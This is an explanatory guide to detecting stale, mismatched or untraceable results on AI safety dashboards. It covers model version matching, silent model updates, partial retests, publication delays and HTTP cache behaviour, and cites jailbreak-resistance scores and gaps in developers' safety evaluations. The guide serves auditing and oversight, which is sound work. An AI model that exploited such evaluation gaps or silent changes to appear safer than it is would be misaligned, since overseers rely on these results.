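# Stale and untraceable results on AI risk dashboards: how to detect, date and audit them

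## What an AI risk dashboard shows and what counts as current

An AI risk dashboard is a page that presents safety test results or risk ratings of AI systems for people to act on. AI developers publish dashboards about their own models, research groups and nonprofits publish them about other organisations' models, and companies keep private ones for the AI tools their staff use. Each entry is usually a percentage, rank, letter grade or colour, and it should come from a test that someone ran on a particular system on a particular day. Developers change their systems often, so an entry can be correct for the day of the test but wrong for the system people are using when they read it.

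Take an invented dashboard for a company's customer-service chatbot. The whole page consists of three short statements:

> Refuses 97% of jailbreak attempts. Status: green. Updated today.

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into doing what its safety training should prevent. The invented page doesn't identify the model, the test, the tester or the number of attempts. Readers will probably still believe that the 97% describes the chatbot in front of them, that it holds now, that somebody measured it, and that the attempts in the test resemble the ones real users will make, but the page's words don't support any of these beliefs. Nobody has stated how low the percentage could fall before green turned to amber. "Updated" could mean that the company updated the test, the arithmetic or only the web page. Even at face value, 97% is less comforting than it looks, because attackers can try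 again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

### Who measures, what they show and what they promise

Real dashboards give more detail than the invented one, but they differ a good deal in what they promise about time.

OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) in May 2025 to publish results from tests it ran itself. The tests measure whether a model complies with requests for disallowed content, whether it withstands jailbreaks, how often it makes factual errors, and whether it follows the right party when instructions conflict. One of the jailbreak scores, goodness@0.1, covers only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. Suppose 3% of techniques work on every prompt and each attempt either succeeds or fails. OpenAI could then accurately report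 that the model refuses 97% of all attempts, or that it scores about 70% on goodness@0.1, where the successful 3% make up nearly a third of the techniques counted.

OpenAI contrasted the hub with its system cards (a developer's published reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards). The cards describe a model at launch, whereas the hub would let OpenAI share figures "on an ongoing basis" and update them "periodically". OpenAI gave no interval, so even yearly updates would be consistent with this. It also described the results as a subset of its tests and as a "snapshot" (a copy of data, or of a model, frozen at one moment). According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the hub at launch covered models such as GPT-4.1 through 4.5.

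By late 2026 OpenAI was posting its system cards and their addenda on a separate site, *Deployment safety*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, is dated 4 May 2026 and has its own section on jailbreaks. In November the site's recent items included an addendum for a 29 October update to the model GPT-6 Luna. The front page gives no update interval. Separate dated documents make it easier to see which model a figure belongs to, but a reader who wants the present state of one model has to find its card and every later addendum.

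Independent testers have less access to the systems but no product to defend. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced its AI Dashboard in late 2025 in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Its staff run the same tests on every developer's models, which makes the scores comparable. Six of the tests feed a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

- whether a model refuses hazardous virology questions
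- whether AI agents resist jailbreaks
- how overconfident a model is on hard academic questions
- whether it lies under pressure
- whether it deceives in text-based games
- whether it does wanton harm in such games

At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 33.6, and the newsletter described it as "currently the safest frontier model". The announcement set no update interval. The newsletter still includes the word "currently", long after Anthropic released newer models.

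Gray Swan, an AI security company, promises in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to run its benchmarks on each new model release, rather than on fixed dates, and to publish every result. By late 2026 the tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan states that the figure for its chemical and biological tests is the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. The promise covers new models well but gives little indication of how often Gray Swan retests models already listed, which matters because a developer can change a model's safeguards without releasing a new model.

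Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform and organises its findings by quarter. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four areas: cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control over AI systems. According to Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the report for the first quarter of 2026 came out on 29 May, eight weeks after the quarter ended. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July and an update on the risk indices on 12 August. The newsletter's posts up to the end of October include no later report with a quarter in its title, though Concordia may publish on the platform without a newsletter post. A quarter in a title suggests quarterly updates but does not guarantee them, so anyone relying on the platform should check the date of its latest figures.

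The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, grades companies rather than testing models. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts read evidence on nine companies, sorted under 37 indicators, and gave letter grades from A to F. Some of the evidence is benchmark scores produced by others, and much of it concerns policies, governance and public statements. The best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The index is the most explicit about timing of the public dashboards here. It is "biannual", its evidence runs to 3 June 2026, and the institute warns on the index's web page that later events are missing. Someone who read the July edition in early December was therefore looking at evidence six months old, with some benchmark scores from mid-May. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models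 perform in production.

Internal monitoring screens are for the organisation that uses the AI. The software company Mend.io sells one, and its documentation page, *AI Security Dashboard*, describes an overview of the "current state and trends" of a customer's applications. Each viewer sees only the data that their permissions allow. An administrator gets totals across many projects, while a team member gets totals for the few assigned to them, so two colleagues can see different but correct numbers at the same time. The word "current" doesn't specify how old the data can be, so a buyer would want to know how often the software collects fresh data.

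Continuous assurance is the claim that someone checks a system's safety often enough for the stated status to hold at any time. None of these promises goes that far, since schedules such as "periodically", "biannual" and "each new release" leave gaps in which a system can change unobserved. The invented page's green status and "updated today" label come much closer to making that claim, with far less evidence to support it.

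### The four times behind one date

Three terms help explain what "current" could mean. A run is one execution of a test on one version of a system with fixed settings. A result is the figure or rating computed from one or more runs. A model version is the exact set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and settings that someone tested or a developer serves to users. It is narrower than a product name, since a developer can release a new version under the same name.

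Every result on a screen then has four times:

1. when the test ran
2. when someone computed the result
3. when someone, or more often a program, built the page
4. when a person reads it

A public folder kept by Stanford (2025) shows some of these times. It holds one run from HELM Safety, a suite of five safety tests. The run used the SimpleSafetyTests test on the version of OpenAI's o1 model with 17 December 2024 in its name. The files with the run's settings, detailed record and statistics are listed as last modified at 21:54 on 9 February 2025, and the files for displaying the run at 09:14 the next morning. The display files were therefore last modified more than eleven hours after the statistics, and both nearly two months after the date in the model version's name.

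Even here the time of the test is a little uncertain. A modification time records when a program last wrote a file, and five files with the same minute were probably written together at the end, so the model could have given its answers earlier. The folder does supply a good part of the result's provenance (the record of who produced it and from which system, data, code and settings), whereas the invented page supplies none.

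Suppose the test behind the invented 97% ran on 3 March, an analyst computed the figure on 10 March, and a program rebuilds the page every night. A customer reads it on 1 September. The result's as-of date, the date on which what it describes was true, is 3 March. Its age, counted from the as-of date to the moment of reading, is 182 days. The label "Updated today" is still true because the program rebuilt the page.

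"Last updated" can refer to any of the first three times, so a reader should not guess which one it means. The copy of the hub from its launch gives a single date, 14 May 2025, above results for several models that OpenAI had released at different times. That is most naturally read as the date the page was updated. The date of a computation is different, because a result can change without any new test of what it mostly describes. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, announced new weights for RiskRubric, its scoring scheme for AI services. Security drops from 25% to 20% of the total, reputation is removed, and a new category for agents that exceed their task gets 16%. A service that scores 30 points higher on security than on everything else loses 1.5 points through the new weights even though nobody has repeated the security test, so its score would have a new date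 but rest mostly on old evidence.

Sometimes the date is none of the four. Gray Swan lists 18 November 2026 beside its report on Gemini 4 Neon, and Google DeepMind released the model that day. The date may well be the release date, which would leave the test date unstated.

The delay between building a page and reading it also matters, mostly because of caches. A cache is a stored copy that a server or browser delivers instead of requesting the page from the source again. If a reader's browser delivers yesterday's copy of the invented page, the word "today" on it means yesterday, whereas a calendar date would still be correct. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index on 1 December 2026, handles a related problem simply, with a note at the top that the article shows the results as of launch and a link to the live leaderboard.

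### Three faults that look alike

A result is stale when someone presents it as current after its age, or a change in the system, has made it unreliable. Yesterday's result is no longer safe to rely on if the developer replaced the model this morning, but a year-old result on an unchanged model may still be good if attackers' methods have not changed much since.

The 97% on the invented page could be wrong or out of date for three reasons, and the page would look the same in each case. The company may have tested this chatbot in March, and users may have since found jailbreaks that the test did not include. The company may have switched the chatbot to a different model in August, in which case the 97% is the old model's result. Or a designer may have typed "97%" into a mock-up, and nobody removed it before the page went live.

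Besides old results, a dashboard may show results about a different system, and these can be recent. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) reported that the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300 of attack cost. This result doesn't directly measure Gemini 4 Neon, and a dashboard that labelled it only "Gemini" would invite confusion between the two. A single document can also mix systems. In the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, the entries for the developer xAI refer to Grok 4.1 under bug bounties, Grok 4.2 under fine-tuning and Grok 4.3 under benchmarks. That may be acceptable for grading a company's conduct, but the entries need to be sorted by version before they are used as evidence about the Grok that someone uses today.

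PromptFluent's public *CISO Dashboard* (for chief information security officers) is probably a simple example of the third case, a result that nobody measured. It shows an overall risk score of 67, "↑ 3 pts from last month", and 285 users of unapproved AI tools, but names no organisation that these figures could describe. The figures, including the monthly trend, are therefore most likely sample data.

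In a subtler form, a real average hides a missing measurement. When the Future of Life Institute copied the Center for AI Safety's figures in May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview had an average of 56.32 but no score on the test of jailbreak resistance in agents. Its average covered only the other five tests, while every other model with scores had all six. Those models scored between 41.5 and 90.91 on the missing test. A score in that range would have put Qwen's six-test average between 53.9 and 62.1, enough to place it ahead of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 or behind DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The institute's table marks the gap as "N/A", but a dashboard that showed only the averages would hide it.

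The three faults need different repairs, so it helps to identify the fault before ordering a new test. The quickest way is to ask the dashboard's owner for the run behind the figure. If there is no run, the figure should come off the dashboard until a test has been done, and adding a date would not fix it. If the run lists a different model version from the one users get, the test has to be run on the users' version, because repeating it on the listed version would still measure the wrong system. If the run exists and the version matches, the remaining question is whether the result is too old.

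## Check which version of the system was tested

A test result applies to the system in use only if the tested system and the served one match in every respect that could change the result. Checking this takes four steps:

1. Find the tested version. The record of the run should give the model's exact identifier and settings.
2. Find the served version. For a company's own chatbot, look in its configuration and at the identifier that the provider's API (the interface through which software calls a model) returns with each answer.
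3. List the differences in weights, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), reasoning effort (how much intermediate reasoning the model produces before it answers), filters and tools.
4. Decide whether any difference could change this particular result. If so, run the test again.

Some model identifiers refer permanently to one snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can point at a newer snapshot at any time. If the record contains only an alias, someone has to find out which snapshot it pointed to on the day of the run.

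Suppose the company behind the invented dashboard finds the record of its 3 March run and compares it with the chatbot's settings on 1 September. The details in this table are invented too.

| Part of the system | Tested on 3 March | Served on 1 September | Could it change the 97%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | February snapshot | August snapshot | Yes |
| System prompt | Version 4 | Version 6, with new text on refunds | Possibly |
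| Reasoning effort | High | Low | Yes |
| Filter on answers | Off | On | Yes, probably upwards |
| Tools | None | Search of customer records | Yes, and the test included no attacks hidden in records |

The new weights alone justify a new run. The other differences make it hard even to guess whether 97% is now too high or too low, since the filter probably helps and the lower effort may hurt.

### One product name, two versions

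On 6 August 2026, ChatGPT users got new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. People using the coding tool Codex or ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions, which had the same names. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), tells the versions apart by adding the month. A company that uses Codex and copies an August figure under the heading "GPT-5.6 Sol" has a recent result for the wrong version.

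Some scores rose and others fell between the two versions of Sol where OpenAI reported both. On harmful cybersecurity requests, the score for safe responses rose from 0.981 to 0.999 for prompts drawn from real use but fell from 0.998 to 0.982 for synthetic prompts. On dual-use biology requests, it rose from 0.911 to 0.945. These differences are small, but the August tables for gore, sexual content and self-harm have no July column, so a Codex user can't assume that the differences in those categories are also small.

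Reasoning effort can also mislead readers of the same card. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest effort it deploys, because most use happens there, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the models can do. But the update also gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for effort, and the safety scores don't cover its higher settings. OpenAI also ran its tests of disallowed content without the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, so the full product should do better than the model did alone.

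### How far scores moved under one name

Before August, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI launched it in early May 2026 and updated it later that month and again on 24 June, without changing the name. The August card includes all three versions in the same tables.

The metric, which OpenAI calls not_unsafe, is the share of responses that don't break its content policy, so higher is better. OpenAI built the prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a score of 0.829 doesn't mean 17% of ordinary answers break the policy. For the simulated conversations, a program plays a difficult user over many turns, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply.

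| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The failure rate on sexual content involving minors fell from 17.1% to 0.9% with the May update, then rose to 6.1% in June. OpenAI didn't report the number of prompts or a significance test for the rise, so part of it could be chance.

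The public descriptions of these updates gave little reason to recheck safety scores. The technology site Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes release notes about easier reading, better pacing and the removal of a writing feature. For the June update, Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) lists better detection of users' goals, better shopping results and less formulaic formatting. OpenAI may also have done safety training for both updates, but a dashboard owner who read only these descriptions would probably have kept the launch figures.

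The self-harm score fell from 0.967 to 0.901 when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June version, a statistically significant drop. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the new model online, and said it would investigate the disparity. Both findings could be right, because the simulated conversations concentrate on hard cases, which are rare in ordinary traffic, and an online trial could easily miss a change among them. The simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. The online trial is probably the better evidence for typical use, but I wouldn't use it to dismiss the lower score for people in a crisis.

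### A changed model or a changed measurement

The launch figures in the table above differ from those OpenAI published at launch. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant 0.703 for gore in its 4 May card, but gave the launch version 0.604 in its August card. Both cards also include the older GPT-5.3 Instant, which helps explain the difference.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant, May card | GPT-5.3 Instant, August card | GPT-5.5 Instant, May card | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch, August card |
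|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.604 |
| Hate | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.810 | 0.829 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.924 | 0.816 | 0.913 | 0.839 |

Both models' scores moved in the same direction on all four tests. That would be an odd coincidence if the models had changed, but we would expect it if OpenAI had changed the prompts, the policy or the grading. OpenAI warns that all three change over time and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards.

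Ignoring the warning can reverse a conclusion. Comparing the self-harm score from the May card (0.913) with the one for August's GPT-5.6 Sol (0.901) shows a slight decline since launch. Using the restated launch score of 0.839 instead shows an improvement of about six points. The safe practice is to take both figures from one table or to run the new test on the old version.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one OpenAI deployed on 3 October. Two of the tests were new, so OpenAI ran them retrospectively on the August version. The score for avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the score for conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions rose from 0.273 to 0.926. Because OpenAI ran the same tests on both versions, most of these gains must come from changes to the model.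 Accuracy on short factual questions, however, fell from 0.46 to 0.44.

Old results can make a system look better or worse than it is. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, 24 days after the update went live. Anyone who relied on tests of the August version in those weeks would have thought ChatGPT less safe in such conversations than it was.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) takes its comparison values for older models from "recent snapshots" of them. A column headed with an older model's name may therefore describe a later version than the one OpenAI launched.

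### What an outsider can trace

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) investigated how far someone outside a company can match a served model to its safety tests. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). They based the scores on public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access.

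The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, from 23 for OpenAI down to 8 for Meta. On a separate four-point scale, six hosts scored three and Fireworks AI scored two. The questions that bear most directly on version matching had these results:

| Question | Developers with a yes |
|---|---|
| Does the safety evaluation specify the exact version tested? | 1 of 9 |
| Can an outsider connect the served API model to a published safety evaluation? | 0 of 9 |
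| Does the developer repeat and republish the evaluation when it updates a model? | 6 of 9 |
| Does it describe safety differences between versions? | 6 of 9 |
| Does it describe safety differences between tiers, such as standard and mini? | 6 of 9 |
| Does it link its content policy to specific versions? | 0 of 9 |
| Does it publish safety metrics as numbers? | 7 of 9 |
| Does it disclose which API version its chatbot uses? | 0 of 7 |
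| Does its change log include changes to the chatbot? | 1 of 7 |

Most of these developers publish safety figures, but hardly any say exactly which version the figures belong to. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", whereas the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to connect the two. Only Anthropic was credited with identifying exact versions, and only partially. It stated that it had tested the final snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

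The zero on the second question is partly due to a strict standard. Abraham and Bucknall wanted a way to verify that the served model is identical to the tested one, and they treated the identifier in an API response as an unverified claim by the provider. A reader who accepts that claim has a better chance of matching the two versions for recent Anthropic models. For the other eight developers, the missing version is a problem even for that reader.

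One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence without rescoring them, so a difference of a few points shouldn't matter much. The scores measure only public disclosure, so a developer with perfect internal records could still score zero.

The host can also change a model's results. Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can produce different refusal rates on each. Numerical precision can also affect answers, and Together AI was the only host to disclose the precision at which it runs each model. Replicate gives each deployment a content hash (a fingerprint computed from its files) and keeps old versions available, so a tester can later check that a copy is identical. Exact matching is therefore technically possible, at least for models whose files the host holds.

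As a remedy, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

- A large shift in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter, the tools or the routing of requests would require a logged disclosure within a fixed time.

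Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest, because six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and they accept that providers could tune their models to the fixed prompts while behaviour changes on other prompts. Nobody can know whether the first two triggers have been met without running some tests after each update. The third takes much less work, and a chatbot's owner can adopt it at once for the components the owner controls.

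### What developers say about their own releases

The Future of Life Institute has asked developers whether the flagship model they released was the same version that went through the final round of safety evaluations. In the institute's July 2025 survey, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI all said yes, but OpenAI explained that it had tested an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. By December, OpenAI was telling the institute that it had run all the internal evaluations in its system card on the final checkpoint.

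In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai answered yes. Google DeepMind chose the option for companies that had modified the model and documented every change, but explained that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro hadn't mentioned some "very minor fine-tuning changes" made after testing, and that its fuller reports give such details. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that explanation better fits the third option, undocumented changes. The same text about Gemini appears in OpenAI's column, apparently by mistake, so OpenAI's latest answer is unclear.

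These answers are useful, but nobody outside the companies checked them, and a "yes" applies only to the day of release. GPT-5.5 Instant had its first update within the month.

### The same weights in a different system

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 but published a system card only for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author complained about this in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026). They had noticed the gap after they accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and got unexpectedly high scores.

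They later corrected the post. Pro is probably the Thinking model using extra computation for each answer, rather than a separate model. It may, for instance, produce several lines of reasoning and select the best. OpenAI had described the Pro version of GPT-5 similarly, as gpt-5-thinking with a setting for parallel computation.

If GPT-5.4 Pro runs the same weights as GPT-5.4 Thinking with extra computation, some of Thinking's results may carry over. A commenter on the post suggested that OpenAI thinks safety checks on a model should already allow for anything users might build on top of it. That is a fair argument for refusals, since the same weights produce them, but it's weaker for capabilities, because extra computation can make a system better at dangerous tasks. Mahajan and the co-author point out that OpenAI tested GPT-5's Pro version separately on biology for this reason. A dashboard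 could reasonably show Thinking's refusal scores for Pro, with a label, but should treat Thinking's capability scores as a minimum for Pro.

### A dated endpoint and a reversed finding

A date in a model identifier is supposed to mean that the model stays fixed. Liu (2026) reports an apparent exception in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. An agent tried eleven styles of answering, GPT-4o judged the answers against each other, and the agent shifted towards the styles that won. Liu then measured how strongly preferences learned on one kind of task affected the agent's choices on another. Zero means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

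In May 2026 the average over eight repetitions was 1.18. In June all eight repetitions gave exactly zero, with the same protocol and the same endpoint (gpt-4o-2024-08-06). Liu concluded that a silent model update was the only plausible explanation.

Other explanations look at least as likely. Both batches went through a reseller, which may have sent the June requests to a different model or returned faulty responses. On 27 June Liu repeated the experiment through another reseller, with five repetitions, and the strong effect was back at 1.25. The exact zeros are also suspicious, because the agent chooses styles at random and its preferences should differ a little from run to run unless a fault stopped them from updating. Liu had already excluded a different GPT-4o result with zeros as a data artifact.

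The episode is weak evidence of a silent update, but silent updates are a real risk for safety dashboards. OpenAI and many other testers use language models to grade responses in their safety tests. If the grader changes, the score can change even when the tested model stays the same. The record of a run should therefore include the grader's version and how the tester accessed each model.

### When a partial retest is enough

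Developers don't repeat every test after every update. Full testing takes time, and requiring it for every small change could delay safety improvements such as the October 2025 update to GPT-5. Whether a partial retest is enough depends on why the developer skipped the other tests. OpenAI gives three reasons in its August card for GPT-5.6.

The strongest reason for not rerunning a test is that its result couldn't change the verdict. Three biological design tests help to decide, by majority, whether a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.27% on one, against a threshold of 30%, and 12.55% on another, against 90%. Those two results settled the majority, so OpenAI skipped the third test, on the packaging of virus shells. This is sound for the verdict, but it leaves no August score for that test. The July score of 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600, should keep its July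 label.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints and said it had added no training designed to advance cyber skills between those checkpoints and the final versions. This is reasonable but less certain, because training for one purpose can affect other behaviour. OpenAI said it skipped the tests of AI self-improvement because August's Sol performed similarly to July's on several general tests. That argument depends on how far below the threshold the July version was, which the August card doesn't give.

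A check that takes less work can help a developer decide which tests to repeat. For the July release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. OpenAI used the results to predict that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5 itself, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Such a simulation is good at catching changes in ordinary use but less suited to rare, severe harms or determined attackers, so developers still need the difficult tests for those.

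When a score has a pass mark, it helps to compare its margin above that mark with how far scores have moved after past updates. Suppose the invented company turns its status amber below 95%. Its score of 97% then has a margin of two points, while the May update to GPT-5.5 Instant moved the gore score by 19 points and the June update moved the score on sexual content involving minors by five. Those tests are harder than the company's, so its own score may move less, but a two-point margin is too small to justify skipping the jailbreak test after the weights change.

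The retest also has to be large enough. With 100 independent attempts and a true refusal rate of 97%, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 100), or about 1.7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 97% from 95%. Reducing it to half a percentage point takes about 1,160 attempts. A retest of 100 attempts could reveal a large drop in refusals, but it couldn't justify keeping the status green.

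## Find where delay enters between the test and the screen

A correct result for the right model version can still take weeks to reach the screen, or get stuck on the way. Suppose, with new invented dates, that the company behind the chatbot page runs its jailbreak test every Monday. One program exports the results every night, and another rebuilds the page every morning. The test on 2 March gives the 97%. The export on the night of 9 March still contains that result because the company hasn't finished grading that day's test, and every later export fails. When a customer reads the page on 6 April, it correctly says "Updated today" because it was rebuilt that morning, but the result is 35 days old.

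The company also tested the chatbot on 9, 16, 23 and 30 March, so its database holds four newer results that customers can't see. Rerunning the test to update the old figure would only add a fifth.

Working backwards from the screen until a newer result turns up will locate a fault like this. Here the browser, the built page and the exported file all have the 2 March result, but the database has the 30 March result, so the fault must lie between the database and the exported file.

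| Stage | Normal delay at the invented company | What a failure looks like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test schedule | 7 days between tests | No new run, and often no error message | Raise an alarm if 8 days pass without a run |
| Grading | 1 day, including review | A run with no result | List the runs that have no result |
| Review | Same day | A finished result with no approval | Compare waiting times for good and bad results |
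| Database export | Up to 1 day | An exported file older than the database | Compare the newest test date in each |
| Page build | Up to 1 day | An old page, or a new page with old results | Compare the page with the exported file |
| Content delivery network | 10 minutes | An old page with no error | Compare its copy with the page on the company's own server |
| Browser | None after a fresh load | One reader sees older figures than another | Open the page on a second device |

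These delays are only examples, and real ones vary a lot.

### Tests, grading and review

A scheduled test that never starts may not produce an error, so an alarm has to go off when an expected run is missing. An outside tester's scorecard can stay online long after its author has moved on, so it's worth checking whether anyone still maintains it before treating its grades as current. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on their safety practices, was the project of one unfunded person, Zach Stein-Perlman, whose forum profile now lists it under "Previously".

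A program may take minutes or hours to grade a run, while human graders may need days. Either delay is fine if the owner knows how long grading usually takes and notices when a run takes longer.

Review can bias a dashboard as well as delay it if bad results take longer to approve than good ones. Suppose managers approve good scores within a day but spend three weeks discussing bad ones. After a drop in safety, the dashboard would show the earlier, better score for about three extra weeks. This error would favour the company even if nobody had falsified anything. Comparing approval times for rises and falls in the score would reveal the pattern.

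### Exports and page builds

Many dashboards are static pages. A program reads the exported results once, writes them into a page and puts that page on a server. Every reader gets the same page until the program runs again, even if the database changes in the meantime.

If the build program stops, the date on the page stops changing, and an attentive reader can notice. The March fault is harder to see because the build still succeeds. The program reads the old exported file and puts a new date on the page, so a log of successful builds would not show the fault.

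A better check is a daily program that compares the newest graded result in the database with the result on the public page, and raises an alarm if a graded result hasn't appeared there after two days. At the invented company, the 9 March result was ready on 10 March, so the alarm would have gone off on 12 March, 25 days before the customer's visit. The same check catches failed builds and most cache problems.

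### How caches deliver an old page

Several caches usually sit between the company's server, called the origin, and the reader. The browser has one, and a content delivery network (a group of servers that keep copies of websites closer to their readers) has others. *HTTP Caching*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, sets out the rules for cached copies. HTTP is the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange pages. The origin sends each page with headers, which are lines of information that the browser normally doesn't display.

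The header `Cache-Control: max-age=600` lets a cache reuse its copy for 600 seconds without contacting the origin server. The header `Age: 300` means that the origin generated the response, or confirmed the copy was still valid, about 300 seconds ago. The copy is "fresh" while its age is below the limit and "stale" afterwards.

In HTTP, these words describe the copy of the page, not the test result on it. On 6 April, a copy of the invented page could have an Age of 300 seconds while the result on it was 35 days old, or about three million seconds. When a cache checks its copy with the origin server and the copy is still valid, Age restarts from zero, even though the figures haven't changed.

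A low Age therefore doesn't mean the result is recent, and a missing Age header doesn't prove that the page came straight from the origin, because some software may not calculate the header. In *Cache*, Nakamura (2024) proposed a patch to add the calculation to the web server nginx, which suggests that nginx didn't do it at the time.

If the origin server doesn't limit how long a cache can reuse a page, the cache may choose a limit itself. Fielding and colleagues give a typical limit as 10% of the time since the page last changed. A cache that copies a dashboard page 70 days after its last change could then reuse the copy for seven days. If the owner published a much worse result the next morning, some readers wouldn't see it for most of a week. This delay can be longest for pages that rarely change, so their owners should always set a limit.

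*HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) defined two settings that let caches deliver copies after their freshness limit has passed. Both have good uses, and *Stale-While-Revalidate, Stale-If-Error Available Today* (Souders) announced support for them at Fastly, which runs a content delivery network.

With stale-while-revalidate, the cache delivers its old copy at once and fetches a new one in the background. The reader doesn't have to wait, but whoever triggers the refresh gets the old page. This hardly matters for a busy page with a window of 30 seconds. But if the window is a day and the only reader opens the page at nine every morning, they always get the copy fetched the morning before. Loading the page twice, a few seconds apart, usually exposes the problem, because the second load gets the new copy.

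With stale-if-error, the cache delivers its old copy when the origin fails. In Nottingham's example, a page has a max-age of 600 seconds and a stale-if-error of 1,200. After 900 seconds, the cache requests a new copy and the origin returns an error. The cache can then send the reader the old page with an Age of 900 and the code "200 OK", which normally means success. The cache must pass on the error only after the Age exceeds 1,800 seconds.

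A monitoring program that checks only for "200 OK" would report no problem throughout. The only remaining sign that the copy is old is an Age value higher than the max-age, and few readers look at headers. In 2010, Nottingham expected old copies to carry a warning header as well, but Fielding and colleagues have since retired that header because few systems generated it or showed it to users.

Even without `stale-if-error`, the standard lets a cache that has lost contact with the origin deliver old copies in some circumstances. The setting `must-revalidate` prevents this by requiring the cache, once the limit has passed, to check with the origin or return an error. Fielding and colleagues reserve it for cases where a failed check could cause incorrect operation, such as a financial transaction that silently doesn't happen. A dashboard that staff use to decide whether a chatbot stays online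 arguably qualifies. For a public page that people read for background, an old copy with a clear test date is probably more useful than an error.

Browsers can also add delay. The Back button can bring up a page that has already expired, and HTTP's freshness rules can't make a browser refresh a page that is already open. A dashboard on an office wall could therefore show Monday's figures all week unless the page includes code that fetches new ones.

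A dashboard's owner doesn't control copies on other people's websites. On 7 February 2026, a third-party copy of OpenAI's safety evaluations hub still had the line "Last updated: May 14, 2025", which was then 269 days old. The original can change while a copy stays the same, so the old date doesn't show that OpenAI had neglected the hub. Anyone who reaches a dashboard through a search engine should check the web address before drawing conclusions from the date.

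### Monitoring tools that repeat the last value

Internal dashboards often take their figures from a monitoring tool. When new data stop arriving, the tool can leave a gap, repeat the last value or insert a placeholder. Prometheus, a widely used open-source tool, collects figures from other programs at short intervals and stores each with a timestamp. According to Prometheus' *Querying basics*, a request for the value at a given moment returns the newest figure from the previous five minutes by default. If a program stops reporting a figure, Prometheus marks the series as stale and returns nothing, leaving a gap on the graph.

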